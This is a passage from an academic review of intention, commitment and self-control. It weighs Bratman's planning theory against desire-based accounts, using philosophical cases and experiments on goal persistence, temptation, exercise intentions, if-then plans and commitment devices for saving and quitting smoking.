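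They also have to expect that they will go on finding the arch worth building. Otherwise they would need to trick or bribe their later selves into continuing, like someone who hides fattening food so she can't eat it later. Ferrero thinks that activities with this kind of unity, such as playing a sonata and sustaining some personal relationships, make up a large part of what people value.

Ferrero's argument gives Ann a better reason to endorse planning than its usefulness does. If she loves playing sonatas, she can't consistently wish to be rid of the capacity that lets her play them. The argument doesn't show that planning agents are better off than other creatures, since the bacterium doesn't care about sonatas and loses nothing by being unable to play them. Ferrero allows that the will may still be a mixed blessing. The same capacity lets someone spend ten years on a failed novel. But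 reflective stability requires only that Ann herself would endorse planning, given what she cares about, so she can be glad to be one of Velleman's magicians even if he is right about them.

### An addict who plans well

An agent may endorse planning in general but reject the plan she is carrying out. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wholeheartedly opposes the craving. Frankfurt doesn't count him as ambivalent, because he takes only one side in the conflict. Hinchman imagines that this addict also plans well. He has resolved to give up drugs, but in the grip of his addiction he works out how to buy them and when to use them. He reaches his dealer's house but hesitates on the front step.

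The addict might be hesitating because of his resolution to quit. If he went home for that reason, he would be acting on his better judgement. But he might be hesitating because the dealer frightens him, as he has on every previous visit. If fear alone drove him away, he would be no closer to quitting, and he would be failing to carry out a plan he hadn't given up. Hinchman calls this "akrasia within akrasia", because the addict is already acting against his better judgement by trying to buy drugs.

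Hinchman concludes that the addict's plan to use drugs is rationally stable even though it isn't fully his own. The addict treats the plan as his own while he follows it, telling himself that he will use drugs "just one more time" and imagining that he will look back without regret. When he resolves to quit, he instead imagines being glad that he stopped. Hinchman uses this example to argue against Bratman. On Hinchman's reading, Bratman explains stability by whether an action really belongs to the agent, so he can't allow that the addict's intention is stable.

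Bratman could reply that the addict manages himself over time without governing himself, and that his plan merely persists. Whether this persistence counts as rational depends partly on how we use the word "rational". Both philosophers can accept that the addict's plan to buy drugs is consistent, that he takes the necessary steps, and that he is right to see running away in fear as a lapse from it.

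The addict's planning meets the ordinary tests, and his intention agrees with his craving, but both the intention and the craving conflict with his resolution to quit. Sally is in nearly the opposite position once she has chosen philosophy, because one of her desires still conflicts with her plan but she doesn't reject the plan. How well an intention fits a person's strongest desire is therefore a poor guide to whether the person is in inner conflict. The addict could still endorse planning on reflection, because he would need the same ability to find a clinic and turn up for treatment.

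## Laboratory experiments on keeping to an intention

When Ann picks one of two equally convenient library branches, Bratman expects her choice to be somewhat stable, while Sinhababu expects it to change as easily as her desires do. Psychologists can test these predictions by giving people two equally good goals, letting them set off towards one, and then making the other slightly better.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, did this with a simple computer game. Fifty students used the arrow keys to steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants, equally far from where it started. The experimenters promised a bonus for reaching a restaurant efficiently and never mentioned intentions or commitment. They warned the players that the figure had a 10 per cent chance at each step of drifting into a neighbouring square.

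Each student played ten rounds. The drift was random in the first nine, but the experimenters controlled it in the tenth. As soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the figure slid one square in the opposite direction, which left the other restaurant nearer by two steps. Switching was now more efficient, but 35 of the 50 players (70 per cent) carried on to the restaurant they had first headed for. None of them reported noticing anything unusual about the last round.

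Cheng and colleagues also ran the last round 50 times with a reward-maximising model, adding some randomness because people don't play perfectly. The model went to the nearer restaurant in all 50 runs.

Each player met the planted drift only once, but some of the random drifts had the same effect. In 14 rounds a random drift left a player farther from the restaurant she had first headed for than from the other one, and in 12 of them she went to her first choice anyway. In another 41 rounds a random drift left the player equally far from both restaurants, and players carried on to their first choice in 30 of them. The model did so in 26 of its 52 such rounds.

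Players were also more likely to persist if they had taken more steps before showing where they were going. Each extra step raised the odds of persisting by about 22 per cent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer deliberation produces a firmer commitment, though they counted steps and did not measure deliberation directly.

### Closing off options and planning ahead

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues looked for small-scale cases of people limiting their own later options, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Twenty students played on maps with barriers, where some routes came to a crossroads. One path led to a single restaurant, and the other kept both within reach. The two paths were equally short, so the reward-maximising model took each about half the time.

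People's choices depended on how soon they came to the crossroads. They took the closed path an estimated 65 per cent of the time when the crossroads was two steps from the start, 86 per cent at four steps and 80 per cent at six. When they met it immediately or after one step, they took the closed path slightly less than half the time, but the difference from half was small enough to be chance.

Cheng and colleagues preregistered a second version to check both results and ran it online with 61 people. Players who met the crossroads after four steps took the closed path 64 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who met it at once. Half of the participants saw the same barriers, but with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths kept both restaurants within reach. They took each path about half the time, so the layout of the barriers can't explain the preference.

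People seem to keep their options open until they have decided and then close them. A player who takes the path that leads only to her chosen restaurant may fear changing her mind, as Ulysses did, or she may have stopped thinking about the other restaurant. Either way, her decision affects her later steps, as Bratman's theory predicts.

Bratman also holds that people plan for the distant future while leaving many of the earlier steps unplanned. A third game tested whether players form an intention about their next goal before they reach the current one. Twenty students steered a figure around a screen that always showed two dots. When the figure ate one, a new dot appeared, so the player had to choose between the remaining dot and the new one.

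When the old and new dots were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57 per cent of the time. They also set off towards it faster, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for the new dot. They chose the old dot in 17 per cent of rounds when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4 per cent when it was five steps farther away than the old one.

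This preference was weak. On the curve that Cheng and colleagues fitted to all the rounds, less than one extra step cancelled it. It could also have arisen simply because players had been looking at the old dot for longer. They may have worked out a route to it, or found it easier to notice, without having decided to go there next.

### Whether desires could produce the same results

The reward-maximising model is a weak comparison because its next step depends only on where the figure is now. Any effect of past moves on behaviour would distinguish people from this model, even a tendency to keep pressing the same key. The experiments rule out the view that people only compare the available rewards afresh at each step, a view Sinhababu never held. He needs only desires and beliefs that persist, and he can say that heading for a restaurant makes a player's desire for it more vivid.

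His account of ties still has some difficulty explaining the result. If tiny fluctuations in desire could change a choice between two equal drinks, a two-step advantage should often have changed a choice between two equal restaurants, but it did so for only 15 of the 50 players. To explain the other 35, he has to suppose that choosing a restaurant strengthened the desire for it. That may be true, but Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much players wanted each restaurant after setting off. They made the restaurants equal on the map and assumed that players wanted them equally.

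A more serious alternative explanation adds a penalty for replanning to the reward-maximising model. Suppose that working out a new route, or just turning one's attention to another restaurant, is as much trouble as taking three steps. A player who switches to save two steps then loses more than she gains. Cheng and colleagues accept that such a penalty could explain why players persisted after the drift and why they preferred old dots. It might even explain the closed path, since a player on it has only one restaurant to think about.

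Cheng and colleagues raise several difficulties for this explanation. Some of the maps had no barriers, and seeing which of two restaurants is closer on an empty grid takes very little thought. Working out which path at a crossroads keeps both options open also takes effort, which a player could avoid by choosing at random. Players who had just started preferred the open path, though it should have been the more demanding one. Cheng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chu and Schulz (2022) that involved hardly any planning. Adults and children aged four to six chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and tended to stick with their choice even after it required more of them than the other.

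These are reasons to doubt that people persist only to avoid the effort of calculation, but they could also be avoiding something else, such as the unpleasantness of changing their minds. Cheng and colleagues suggest varying how hard the planning is to see whether people persist more when replanning takes more work.

Explaining players' persistence by the effort of replanning also supports part of Bratman's view, because that effort can affect a player only if she already has a plan and treats changing it differently from making it. A player who takes two extra steps to avoid thinking again may have one of the habits of not reconsidering that Bratman defends. It is still disputed whether her plan is a separate state or consists of desires and beliefs about the route.

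The players may also have persisted because of *sunk-cost bias*, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. This would fit the finding that players persisted more after a longer approach. But until a player showed where she was going, her steps had brought her equally close to both restaurants. Only her last move brought her closer to one of them, and the drift undid it. Players who preferred the old dot had put no effort into reaching it, because they had been steering towards a different one. If there was a sunk cost in these games, it was probably the effort of deciding.

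Past progress does influence people in longer tasks. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), participants chose repeatedly among several goals, each of which paid off only after they had selected it often enough. A good strategy is to pick the goal most likely to succeed from now on. Participants partly did this, but they gave too much weight to their past progress on each goal. A model in which progress builds "momentum" fitted their choices better than rival models did. In a task like this, it is hard to tell whether someone persists because she has formed an intention or because progress has made the goal more attractive to her. The restaurant game separates these two explanations better, because the players had made so little progress towards either restaurant in particular.

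None of these explanations involves temptation. After one beer, Ann strongly wants another and may come to think it would be best. A player whose figure has drifted has at most a slight reason to prefer the other restaurant, and may not have noticed that it is closer. The game can show that decisions have some inertia when desires are evenly matched, but not whether that inertia would survive a strong desire.

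### Playing in company

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues later repeated the restaurant game with 50 new students, each alone in a room. After the planted drift, 28 (56 per cent) persisted. That is seven fewer than in the original experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

They then changed who else was there, using a new group of 50 each time:

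| Setting | Players who kept to their first restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Beside a computer player they took for a person | 88% |
| Beside another person in the same game | 92% |
| Playing alone, with someone reading a book in the room | 86% |

In the second setting, students received their instructions in pairs and went to separate rooms, believing that each would see the other's moves on the screen. The moves they saw actually came from a reward-maximising program that ignored them. In the third setting, two students shared a game. The experimenters told students in both settings that the players' results were independent and that it didn't matter if they chose the same restaurant.

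Players took notice of each other anyway. People paired with the computer player ended up at a different restaurant from it in 70 per cent of rounds, and people paired with each other went to different restaurants in 66 per cent. They were especially likely to avoid the computer player's restaurant if its destination had become clear early in the round. They also took longer to reveal their own choice than people playing alone, as if waiting to see which restaurant was free. All this made their routes less efficient, even in rounds with only random drift.

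In the last setting, the reader sat diagonally behind the player, supposedly to help with computer problems, and did not join in the game. Players revealed their choices as quickly as people who were alone and took equally efficient routes in the first nine rounds. But after the planted drift, 43 of the 50 carried on to their first restaurant.

This is evidence against the idea that players persist only to avoid the work of replanning. A person reading a book doesn't make the route harder to work out, and if her presence had distracted the players, their ordinary navigation should have got worse. Cheng and colleagues think that being in public makes people hold themselves to a social standard on which sticking to one's goals is a virtue. They trace this to early humans' need to rely on each other when they cooperated.

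A defender of desires can accept most of this. Someone who turns round in front of a stranger may feel foolish, and people generally want to look decisive. That would be one more ordinary desire, much like the one that keeps Mele's office worker away from the pub after he has emailed his friends. It can't have acted in quite the same way on the 28 students who persisted with nobody watching, though people can feel foolish alone too.

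The exact figures warrant caution because Cheng and colleagues ran each setting as a separate experiment, and the main result in each depends on a single round per person. But the three social settings gave similar results, and each differed from playing alone by 30 percentage points or more, so the general effect of having company is fairly convincing.

### Acting for an imagined observer

Before they ran these comparisons, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, had proposed that people act as if someone were watching even when they are alone. They turned the idea into a computer model that plays the restaurant game in stages:

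1. At the start, the model gives equal weight to both restaurants and chooses efficient steps.
2. An imagined observer follows the path so far and estimates how likely each restaurant is to be the goal.
3. Once the two probabilities differ by more than 0.08, the model picks a restaurant, with chances that match the observer's estimates. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 are already far enough apart.
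4. From then on it ignores the reward for the other restaurant. It also gets a bonus for entering squares that make its goal clear to the observer.

To calculate the bonus for entering a square, the model takes the probability that a player heading for the chosen restaurant would enter it and the probability that a player heading for the other restaurant would. It then divides the first probability by the sum of the two. The result is 0.5 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if only a player heading for the chosen restaurant would enter the square, so a closed path earns a larger bonus than an open one.

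The model reproduced people's growing preference for the closed path very closely. This isn't strong evidence for the model, because Cheng and colleagues had set two of its numbers, the threshold in step 3 and the weight of the bonus, to match those same choices. They tested it better by keeping both numbers unchanged and looking at how it behaved after a planted drift. In the version with barriers, where the drift put the figure back at an equal distance from both restaurants, the model returned to its first choice in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent for people.

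They also showed recorded paths to 60 new participants, who had to guess where the figure was going. After eight steps, the participants gave the correct restaurant an average probability of 73 per cent when they watched a person's path, 75 per cent for a path from the new model and 66 per cent for one from the plain reward-maximising model. People's destinations were easier to guess than the plain model's. But anyone who settles early on one restaurant and heads straight for it makes her destination easy to guess, whether or not she cares about an observer.

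The model also poorly predicts the choices of people who meet the crossroads immediately. It predicts no preference between the paths before they pick a restaurant, but the people tested online took the open path about two-thirds of the time.

The model offers evidence both for and against a separate state of intention. The bonus for being readable works just like a desire, and after step 3 the model again maximises reward. But it differs from a plain reward-maximiser in that it stops counting one of the rewards, although that restaurant would be as good to reach as before. This is close to Bratman's idea that an intention settles a question and filters out options. The model shows that such a mechanism *could* produce the behaviour, just as Sinhababu showed that desires and beliefs could.

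### Attention and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

If an intention filters out options, it should affect what people notice while they pursue a goal. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. (The first author is the neuroscientist Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) In their task, people built up progress towards a goal and repeatedly decided whether to persist or abandon it for something better. People tended to persist for too long. Those who persisted most also paid more attention to things connected with their goal, and while pursuing it they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives.

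The researchers scanned the brains of 30 healthy volunteers and found that both tendencies were related to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They also tested 26 patients with brain lesions. Patients with damage to this region were less committed to their goals and did better at the task because they were more willing to switch when it was to their advantage.

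The lesion result is stronger evidence than a scan because it suggests that the region helps produce commitment, rather than merely being active at the same time. It also supports Carruthers's view that intentions work through attention. But the same region helps people compare how much different things are worth to them. According to the review *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, parts of the region may put the values of very different options into a common currency. Damage might therefore weaken commitment by changing how much patients want their goal, so the result doesn't show that intentions and desires have separate places in the brain.

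It also complicates the optimist's case, because commitment was a handicap in this task, as it was in the restaurant game. This is partly because the experimenters designed both tasks so that persistence would put people at a disadvantage, which made it easier to see. Outside the laboratory, someone who switched whenever a slightly better option appeared might never finish anything, but these tasks couldn't measure that benefit of commitment.

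### Children and the everyday idea of intention

Children can want things and act on purpose well before they keep to plans as adults do. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, had 50 five- and six-year-olds in Hangzhou play a game with a sequence of goals. Only the six-year-olds tended to stick with the next goal when a new option came up. The effect was moderate, about half a standard deviation.

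The children also did a test of *proactive control*, the ability to prepare for a task in advance instead of reacting when it comes. In both age groups, children who were better at this kept to their plans more often, with a correlation of 0.40. This fits the view that keeping an intention depends on attention. With so few children, though, the correlation is imprecise, and a third factor such as general maturity could explain both abilities.

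Chu and Schulz found persistence in children as young as four, but on an easier task. The children in their study had already chosen a good deed and only had to stay with it, whereas Zhai and colleagues tested for commitment to a goal the child hadn't yet begun to pursue.

Children come to understand what an intention is at about the same age. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of Schult's 2002 experiment with stories, children of five and seven understood that someone fulfils an intention only by carrying out her plan, but children of three and four did not. A desire can be satisfied however the person gets what she wants. If Ann intends to return her library book and a friend happens to return it for her, she gets what she wanted, but she hasn't done what she intended.

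Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how adults draw this distinction. They asked American college students to fill gaps in sentences with verbs such as "want", "hope", "plan" and "decide", and also examined how newspapers and magazines use these words. They concluded that people look for three things before they call a state an intention:

- It is about the person's own action. In the press, verbs of intention concerned the person's own conduct 98 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for verbs of desire.
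- It results from reasoning. When a man's donation to charity was the conclusion he had reached, 97 per cent of students chose a verb of intention. When he was still finding out about charities, only 43 per cent did.
- The person is committed. If a woman had already given notice at work, 84 per cent chose a verb of intention for her move to Europe. If moving there "some day" had been her childhood dream, 15 per cent did.

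The last of these comes close to Bratman's claim that an intention settles a question, so his theory matches how people ordinarily talk. Malle and Knobe deliberately set aside the question of what intentions are. People could use two words for what is in fact one kind of state, just as they might call the same feeling a wish when it is faint and a craving when it is strong.

### Tasks in which people want to stop

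To test whether an intention holds against desire, researchers need people who come to want something that conflicts with their plans, and dull work is a convenient way to produce such a desire. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked students to divide tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurry letters, between two dates. The students chose a division in advance and chose again when the first date arrived, this time putting off more of the work than they had planned.

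This is the kind of preference reversal that Strotz and Ainslie describe, and it is good evidence that people's later desires differ predictably from their plans. The researchers found this reversal for work but very little of it for money. Many students also accepted an offer to make their advance division of the work more likely to count, and those who had put off work were more likely to accept. They seem to have known that their later preferences would differ and to have chosen to act on the earlier ones, as a sophisticated chooser would.

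But the experiment couldn't show much about whether intentions resist desire, because the experimenters asked the students to choose again. On Bratman's and Richard Holton's accounts, an intention protects a person mainly by keeping her from reopening the question, and a student who has to fill in a new schedule has to reopen it. It also isn't clear that the students had formed an intention. They may have only stated a preference about how to divide the work, knowing that they would get to choose again.

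A person's willingness to work can also change for reasons unrelated to dates. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, had people repeatedly decide whether a reward was worth some effort. They explain the choices by two kinds of fatigue, which rise and fall at different speeds and both make people less willing to work for a reward. A tired person may therefore give up because the reward no longer seems worth the effort, which would look the same to an observer as a failure of willpower.

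The distinction matters for Richard Holton's case for a separate faculty of willpower, which relied partly on experiments on *ego depletion*, the supposed tendency of willpower to run out with use. In a typical experiment, some participants do a task that requires self-control, while others do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that also requires self-control. If willpower is a limited supply, the first group should do worse on the second task.

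Many small experiments seemed to find this, but large replications did not. In 2016 Hagger and colleagues published *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, in which 23 laboratories followed the same procedure with more than 2,000 participants. The average effect was about 0.04 of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from zero. Defenders of the idea could reply that the first task hadn't been tiring enough. Vohs and colleagues (2021) then tested it in 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 participants, using procedures that experts had helped to choose, and found an effect of only about 0.06.

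These replications leave little reason to believe that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weaken people's willpower. They remove one of Holton's arguments for a separate faculty, but such a faculty might exist without tiring so quickly. His argument from relapsing alcoholics doesn't depend on ego depletion.

The depletion experiments also have little to do with resolutions. Participants were following an experimenter's instructions in tasks they had no personal stake in. They hadn't decided beforehand to resist something they expected to want, the way Ann does before dinner. Even a large and reliable effect would therefore have been indirect evidence about how people keep to their own decisions.

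## Evidence from daily life, addiction and field trials

Players in the restaurant game had no reason to care which restaurant they reached. Outside the laboratory, people form intentions about things that matter to them, such as getting fit or giving up cigarettes, and often don't carry them out. Exercise is the best-studied example. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of measuring the problem, which is to calculate what share of the people who intended to be active were not. Rhodes and de Bruijn put this share at 46 per cent in 2013. Ten years later, Feil and colleagues pooled 25 samples with 29,600 people and found 47.6 per cent.

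Individual studies vary widely around that figure. Among recent ones, *From Intention to Enactment* gives 35 per cent for a group of students, and *Physical activity behavior pathway from intention to action in older adults* gives 82 per cent for a group of older people. Only 60 of the 332 older people who intended to be active reached the recommended level. Someone who meant to walk more, and did, would still count as a failure if she fell short of it.

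### What changing an intention changes

To find out whether people who exercised did so because they intended to, researchers have to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too. Counting failures to act on intentions doesn't show this. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation but changed behaviour by only 0.36. A behaviour change of that size would put roughly 64 per cent of treated people above the comparison group's average, instead of 50 per cent.

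Even this may overstate the effect of intentions. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, cite 15 further experiments in which the treatment hardly affected intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Those treatments must have worked mainly in some other way, perhaps by making people more confident, and the treatments that did change intentions may have partly worked that way too. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and activity by only 0.15. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, which would be surprising if intentions had no effect.

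Surveys had suggested that intentions have much more control. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies. But as *Inconsistency between words and deeds* points out, part of any such correlation comes from people who neither intend to exercise nor do so. Their behaviour matches their intentions, but they didn't have to carry one out. In Feil and colleagues' pooled figures, 38.7 per cent of people intended to exercise and did, 33.0 per cent intended to and didn't, 26.0 per cent did neither, and 4.2 per cent exercised without intending to. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.37, which sounds respectable even though nearly half of those who intended to exercise did not.

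Habit also inflates the correlation between intention and behaviour. A woman who has run every morning for years will say that she intends to run next week, and she probably will, but she might run just as reliably without forming that intention. In Conner and Norman's review, the average correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.22 once researchers allow for past behaviour. Prestwich (2015) likewise concludes that intentions influence behaviour, but less than the correlations suggested.

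A correlation across people also doesn't show how well any one of them controls herself. Runners may have stronger intentions than non-runners even if a particular runner is no more likely to run on days when her intention is strong. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which about half the variation in people's intentions to be active came from changes within the same person over time. They add that poor measurement can make people seem less in control than they are. Researchers often ask about a vague intention to exercise regularly and then count minutes of activity in a single week, so someone who does what she meant to do may seem to have failed.

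### Failed intentions and changed minds

These studies rarely establish that people have an intention in Bratman's sense. Participants usually rate how far they agree that they intend to do something, and researchers count a rating above some cut-off as an intention. The cut-off in the student study was 4. A person can give a high rating because she thinks exercise is a good idea, or because she wants the researcher to think well of her, without having decided to exercise. If many of the people who failed to act had never decided to, the gap is weaker evidence that intentions are weak than it appears to be.

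People can also fail to act on a decision for reasons other than a conflicting desire. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot to do what they intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when their attention was divided. Others miss a brief opportunity or skip a preliminary step, such as buying condoms. Poorer people carry out fewer of their intentions to look after their health, perhaps because they have less time and money.

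Some people whom researchers count as failing to act on their intentions have sensibly changed their minds. If Ann intends to run on Tuesday and wakes with a fever, she should stay in bed, but a survey that compares Monday's intention with Tuesday's run can't distinguish her from someone who just didn't feel like running. Richard Holton counts only unreasonable revisions as weakness of will, so researchers using his definition would have to know why people revised their intentions. Asking them is of limited help because, as Sheeran and Webb report, people who want to indulge themselves often find a justification, so a good reason may be one that they thought of afterwards.

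One finding supports Bratman's emphasis on stability. In a study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was about 0.60 for people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 for people with relatively unstable ones. This could mean that stable intentions control behaviour better, or that steady desires produce both the stable reported intentions and the behaviour, as Sinhababu would expect. However, Jekauc and colleagues cite research in which people whose intentions varied more from moment to moment were more active. Active people probably intend to exercise at some hours and rest at others, whereas the intentions of someone who never intends to exercise don't vary.

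*What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) found that people are also more likely to keep their intentions to exercise if they enjoy exercising, if it doesn't conflict with their other goals, and if they expect to regret not doing it. Expected regret has this effect in other areas too, which fits Bratman's idea that people hold to a plan partly because they can see how they will look back on it. But enjoyment also matters, so many of the intentions people keep may be ones their desires already supported.

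### Sampling desires as they happen

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) measured how often desires conflict with people's goals by asking them about their desires close to when they had them. The participants were 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg, mostly students, with an average age of 25. For a week, they carried electronic devices that signalled seven times a day, at unpredictable moments within a 14-hour period. At each signal, they reported whether they had a desire or had had one in the past half hour. If so, they rated its strength and said how far it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it.

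People responded to more than 92 per cent of the signals and reported a desire in about half of their responses. Of the 7,827 desires they reported, 28 per cent were for food and 10 per cent for sleep. The average strength was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 7, and people called only 6 per cent of the desires irresistible. Hofmann and colleagues describe most of them as unproblematic.

According to a summary in In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation*, about a third of the desires conflicted with a goal, and people gave in to about one in six of these. *Self-control in daily life* reports that people tried to resist about 42 per cent of the time, so they seem to have tried to resist some desires that conflicted with their goals only slightly or not at all.

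People's success at resisting a desire varied with what they wanted. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), participants resisted 61 per cent of their desires to sleep and gave in to 15 per cent of those they resisted. They resisted 44 per cent of their desires to eat and gave in to 22 per cent of those they resisted.

This is a much better record than people have with exercise, partly because the task is easier. Half of the desires had lasted no more than about 20 minutes when the signal came, and someone who resists a slice of cake at four o'clock counts as successful even if she eats one at eight. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because people said whether they had acted on a desire before they said how far it conflicted with their goals. Someone who had just eaten the cake might play down the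 conflict.

A greater limitation for the dispute about intention is that the researchers asked about goals and not about earlier decisions. A man who wants to lose weight and turns down a biscuit may be keeping a resolution, or he may care more about his weight than about the biscuit at that moment. The study is good evidence that people often don't act on what they want, but it doesn't show that an intention stopped them.

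According to the British Psychological Society, people in Hofmann and colleagues' study resisted their desires less, and gave in more, when others around them were already doing what they themselves wanted to do. In the restaurant game, by contrast, players stuck to their choices more often if someone else was in the room. Ann's friends could help her stop at one beer by knowing about her plan, but not if they are all ordering a second.

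### Fewer temptations instead of more resistance

In *What's so great about self-control?*, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht found that how hard people tried to resist temptation made no detectable difference to their progress on their goals, but people who experienced more temptation made less progress. They signalled participants five times a day for a week to ask about their temptations and their efforts to resist them. Two months later, participants reported how much progress they had made on three goals that mattered to them. Being tempted also left people feeling drained, whether or not they resisted. This finding is about how people feel, so it doesn't revive the theory of ego depletion.

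Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, combined four datasets from 559 people and similarly found that those who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker conflicts between their desires and their goals. When they did have a conflicting desire, they were about as likely to act on it as anyone else. They acted more often on desires that didn't conflict with their goals, but this link was clear only in the two datasets that had suggested it and was too weak to distinguish from chance in the other two.

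These results suggest that some people live in the kind of harmony that optimists describe, with no loss of pleasure. They don't show how people come to live that way. Wenzel and colleagues mention that such people may avoid tempting situations, rely on good habits, or prefer productive activities to immediate pleasure. If Ann decides not to keep beer in the house and then seldom thinks about it, her intention has helped create the harmony, but if she never much liked beer, the harmony didn't depend on her intention.

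Some evidence supports the explanation from desire. *Saying "no" to temptation* (2015) found that people who want to pursue a goal do better than people who feel they have to, because they are less tempted rather than because they control themselves more. Sinhababu could take this as evidence that stable intentions rest on stable desires, and Bruxvoort as support for her advice to become the kind of person whom the second beer doesn't tempt. But success may also come first and reduce temptation. Someone whose essay is going well may find television less attractive than someone who is stuck. Resistance can also still help a person who is tempted. *Self-control in daily life* compared several ways of dealing with temptation and found them about equally effective, with a combination working best.

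### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer devised a simple technique for getting people to carry out their intentions. Someone who intends to exercise adds a plan about when to start, such as "if it is six o'clock, I run." Psychologists call such a plan an *implementation intention*. Seebaß, Schmitz and Gollwitzer explain in *Introduction* that the plan links a particular situation to a particular response in the person's mind, so she notices the situation more readily and begins to act without having to decide again. People can also use the technique against temptation. A student who wants a top grade might plan to say no at once if a friend invites her to a party.

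In Bratman's terms, an if-then plan fills in a detail that a partial plan left open. It also does what Richard Holton wants a resolution to do, because a person who starts running when the clock strikes six has no occasion to reconsider. The clock triggers her run, but only because she planned it that way.

*The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests of such plans. The average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 of a standard deviation, depending on whether a test measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. The plans worked better when people put them in an explicit if-then form, rehearsed them, and were strongly motivated to reach the goal. The effect of motivation suggests that an if-then plan helps people act on a desire but can't easily replace one.

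These averages cover many different tasks, some of them brief and artificial, and journals tend to publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones. In a well-run trial outside the laboratory, described in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) asked some of 877 gym members to choose the days and times they would come over the next two weeks. The others recorded when they had exercised in the previous two weeks. The planners came no more often than the others, although most members thought that planning helps. The plans may have failed because they only named times and didn't link a cue to an action. Planning also seems to work better for something people need to do only once, such as getting a vaccination, since they mainly have to remember it, and forgetting probably isn't why people repeatedly skip the gym.

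### Commitment devices for saving and smoking

A commitment device works differently, by changing a person's options or their consequences. In theory, anyone who foresees a reversal in her preferences should welcome such a device. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance chosen by the client. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only special feature.

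Of those clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened the account. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group. Women whose answers to an earlier survey showed a preference reversal were especially likely to accept. This is good evidence that some people know they will be tempted and want protection against temptation.

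In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers a harsher contract. Those who accepted paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 11 per cent signed up. But smokers offered the contract were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who weren't, and a similar difference remained in a surprise test after a year. If the offer helped only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 points (3 divided by 0.11).

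After a year, no money was at stake any longer, but some smokers whom the contract had helped through the first months were still off cigarettes. They may have kept a resolution, or their cravings may have faded.

A larger American trial shows how much people dislike risking their own money. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) offered some smokers a reward of up to $800 for quitting. They offered others a programme that required a $150 deposit, which smokers would get back with another $650 if they quit. Ninety per cent accepted the reward programme, but only 14 per cent accepted the deposit. Counting everyone who received an offer, 15.7 per cent of the reward group and 10.2 per cent of the deposit group stayed off cigarettes for six months, compared with 6.0 per cent of people who got only the usual help.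 But the researchers estimated that, among smokers who would have accepted either programme, the deposit worked much better than the reward.

Low take-up might mean that most people trust their intentions to hold without help. It might also mean that they don't expect to be tempted, or expect to give in anyway and lose their money. Some may have no money to spare or doubt that the bank will return it. Others may want to keep their options open in case they fall ill or lose their job, which was one of Strotz's explanations. And a smoker who doesn't want to quit has no use for a contract to quit. A refusal looks the same in all these cases, so we can't infer from take-up how many people think they need a commitment device.

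People who accept a commitment contract may still lack foresight. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), John offered clients of a Philippine bank a contract to save in regular instalments, with a penalty for stopping that they chose themselves. Of those who signed, 55 per cent broke the contract and paid the penalty. They knew that they needed a penalty but apparently underestimated how large it had to be. Many real people seem to fall somewhere between the sophisticated chooser in Strotz's model, who never makes this mistake, and the naive one, who never signs.

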